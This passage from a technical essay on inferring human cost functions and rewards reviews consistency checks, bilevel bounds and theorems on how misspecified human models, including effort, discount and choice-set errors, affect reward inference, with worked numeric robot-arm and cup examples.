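A touch at 20 cm passes the check, but so could one by a person minimising something else entirely. Adding conditions makes the check stricter. Suppose that from another starting posture, the best heights are 20 cm for A and 60 cm for B, and that a person touches the bar at 20 cm from the first posture and at 50 cm from the second. Each height is possible by itself, but the first requires B to have a third of the total weight and the second requires three quarters. The closest compromise gives B 60% of the weight and predicts 28 cm and 44 cm. The combined distance from the observed heights is again 10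 cm, so A and B with constant weights can't fully explain both touches.

With realistic numbers of variables, the exact distance is hard to compute, so Bečanović and colleagues bound it from both sides. An ordinary bilevel search finds a mixture whose distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, and a simplified convex problem gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the error that the analyst would accept, a better search won't help and the analyst needs other candidates.

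A small example used five candidate costs and 100 noisy versions of a point that no mixture of those costs could explain. The bilevel search found the correct average distance of 4.09, where the lower bound was 3.78. A residual method chose mixtures whose best points were 6.98 away on average, 71% further than necessary. A residual method may therefore miss the best available mixture when no mixture can explain the data.

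The bounds so far require convex costs and constraints, and the published examples have only two or three variables. Jointed arms and legs don't meet these conditions. Such a bound would be useful for the bar recordings, where constant weights left joint-angle errors of 10° to 15° and we can't tell whether the candidate costs or the fitting caused them.

The check also doesn't guard against irrelevant costs. With each added candidate, mixtures of the costs can explain more movements, so a longer list is more likely to pass, but the walking test suggests that its weights are less likely to be right. Rebula and colleagues propose removing one candidate at a time and seeing how much less consistent the remaining weights become across conditions. Consistent weights are hard to obtain from people, however. Rebula and colleagues cite a pointing study by Berniker and colleagues in which costs based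 on motion and force did not generalise from one condition to another, either because the list lacked the true cost or because people didn't behave reliably.

### When a better model of the person guarantees a better answer

Simulations can test only the faults that researchers think to include, so several researchers have looked for general guarantees. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the relative entropy between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones.

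Hong and colleagues' negative theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any recording. However small the permitted error in the model, there is a possible person who stays within it, for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest value that the range of rewards allows. To prove this, they construct a person whose action probabilities change abruptly at exactly the recorded actions. A wrong effort term usually shifts behaviour smoothly, so the theorem gives little reason to expect such a large error from one.

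Their positive theorem requires that exactly one set of reward parameters fit best under the true model. It also requires the logarithm of an action's probability to be strongly concave in those parameters, with a curvature of at least c, under both the true and the assumed model. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the assumed model's error, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters.

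A wrong effort weight can meet these conditions. Take the person who wants a robot arm 10 cm lower and pushes it 4 cm because the true effort weight λ is 1.5. If the pushes scatter normally around the best push, by the same amount in both models, the theorem gives these bounds:

| Assumed λ | Inferred wish | Actual error | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cm | 6 cm | 15 cm |
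| 0.5 | 6 cm | 4 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 1 | 8 cm | 2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 1.4 | 9.6 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.42 cm |

The guarantee is useful to an analyst who already knows roughly how hard the person finds pushing. If the analyst ignores effort, the guarantee allows an error larger than the wish itself. If the analyst tries to learn λ together with the wish, the first condition fails, because a wish of 6 cm with a λ of 0.5 fits the pushes just as well.

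Hong and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs about how the world works or were still learning the task, but they didn't simulate a wrong effort cost. They also recorded 10 real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players didn't compensate enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the researchers made the assumed model more like the players.

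The error can still be large when the model is of the wrong type. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), compared learners that used a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always used a standard model of noisy choice. The wrong model harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one further away, and the standard learner infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

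### Why a wrong effort term has no general guarantee

Oxford researchers reached more pessimistic conclusions by dropping the assumptions of uniqueness and concavity. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider every possible reward function over a finite number of states and actions, and assume unlimited data. They ask which mistakes about the person still leave the learner with a reward that has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, that ranks all policies in the same order:

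| Assumed model of the person | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational (each action's probability grows exponentially with its value) | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely and every action remains possible | Wrong amount of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for randomness) | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness |

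Skalse and Abate don't discuss effort, but their results apply if we treat the effort cost as part of how a person turns task rewards into actions. Suppose a near cup is worth 5 to a person and takes 1 unit of effort to reach, while a far cup is worth 7 and takes 4. The net values are 4 and 3, so a Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality coefficient of 1 takes the near cup 73% of the time. An analyst who ignores effort concludes that the near cup is worth 1 more. An analyst who gets the near cup's effort right but assumes the far cup takes only 2 units concludes that the cups are equally good. The far cup is actually worth 2 more, so a robot that could easily fetch either cup should bring the far one.

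In general, the learned task reward equals the true one plus the assumed effort minus the true effort. By Skalse and Abate's main lemma, the learned reward ranks all policies correctly only if adding this difference never changes their order. A constant penalty per time step in a task that never ends preserves the order, and so does a term whose total depends only on where the behaviour starts and ends, such as the weighted product of position and velocity for the cart. Most mistakes about effort aren't of these kinds. The less strict entry for Boltzmann-rational people doesn't help either, because their most likely action is the best one once effort is counted, not the best one for the task.

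The same paper proves that a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics also removes the guarantee. A discount rate is a kind of time penalty, because it makes rewards lose a fixed share of their value with each time step. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards, from 0 if they rank all policies alike to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, Skalse and Abate can't rule out a distance of 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. This holds for the three standard models whenever actions have any influence on what happens next. It is the nearest thing to a theorem about a wrong time penalty, though Skalse and Abate leave open the case of hyperbolic discounting, which some models of reaching use.

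Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite rewards. For example, one person may take cup A in 51% of trials and another in 49%. Their rewards are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, because it ignores the strength of a preference.

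Hong and colleagues' measure puts the same two people close together, which explains much of the disagreement. Skalse and Abate correctly object that the squared distance between parameters can be tiny for opposite preferences and huge for identical ones, and that real data rarely single out one reward. But confusing two people who hardly care which cup they get does little harm, so the theorem about small errors is less alarming than it sounds. The case of the cup worth 2 more is more serious, and the mistake there comes from the effort term.

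These statements also concern the worst case among all possible rewards. The analysis of the walker still found its most heavily weighted cost despite an error in the dynamics, the extra leg mass. That analysis considered only mixtures of three costs, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases, provided the true reward is still among them. A short list of candidates can thus protect against errors in the dynamics, but it risks leaving out the true cost.

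They also point to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which is about learners that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes have catastrophic effects. Overlooking a limit on a movement is a mistake of the same type.

### Noticing that the list is incomplete

If the true cost may be missing from the list, a robot should at least detect when no cost on the list explains what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. The effort penalty helps with this detection, even though it dropped out of the learning rule for pushes.

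Suppose a robot's model includes the height of a cup but not the laptop next to it. A person pushes the arm 3 cm down and 4 cm sideways, away from the laptop. If effort is the squared length of the push, this push took 25 units. The easiest push with the same effect on the cup's height would have gone straight down and taken 9 units. The other 16 units are unexplained, because the sideways movement changed nothing in the robot's model. If the person had drifted only 1 cm sideways, the unexplained effort would have been 1 unit.

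In a maximum-entropy model of the sideways movement, the person's estimated consistency is inversely proportional to the unexplained effort, so it is sixteen times lower for the first push. The robot can treat this low estimate as a warning and learn little or nothing from the push, instead of concluding that the person cares strongly about height.

The warning depends on the effort term being roughly right. Someone in a wheelchair may find a diagonal push easier than a vertical one, and a robot that assumes equal effort in all directions would wrongly infer a hidden goal. A tremor can also make a person seem inconsistent. Several pushes are better evidence than one, because a tremor scatters them to both sides, while a person protecting a laptop keeps pushing away from it. To tell whether the person has a hidden goal or just finds one direction easier, the robot could move the laptop to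 the other side of the cup and check whether the pushes change direction too.
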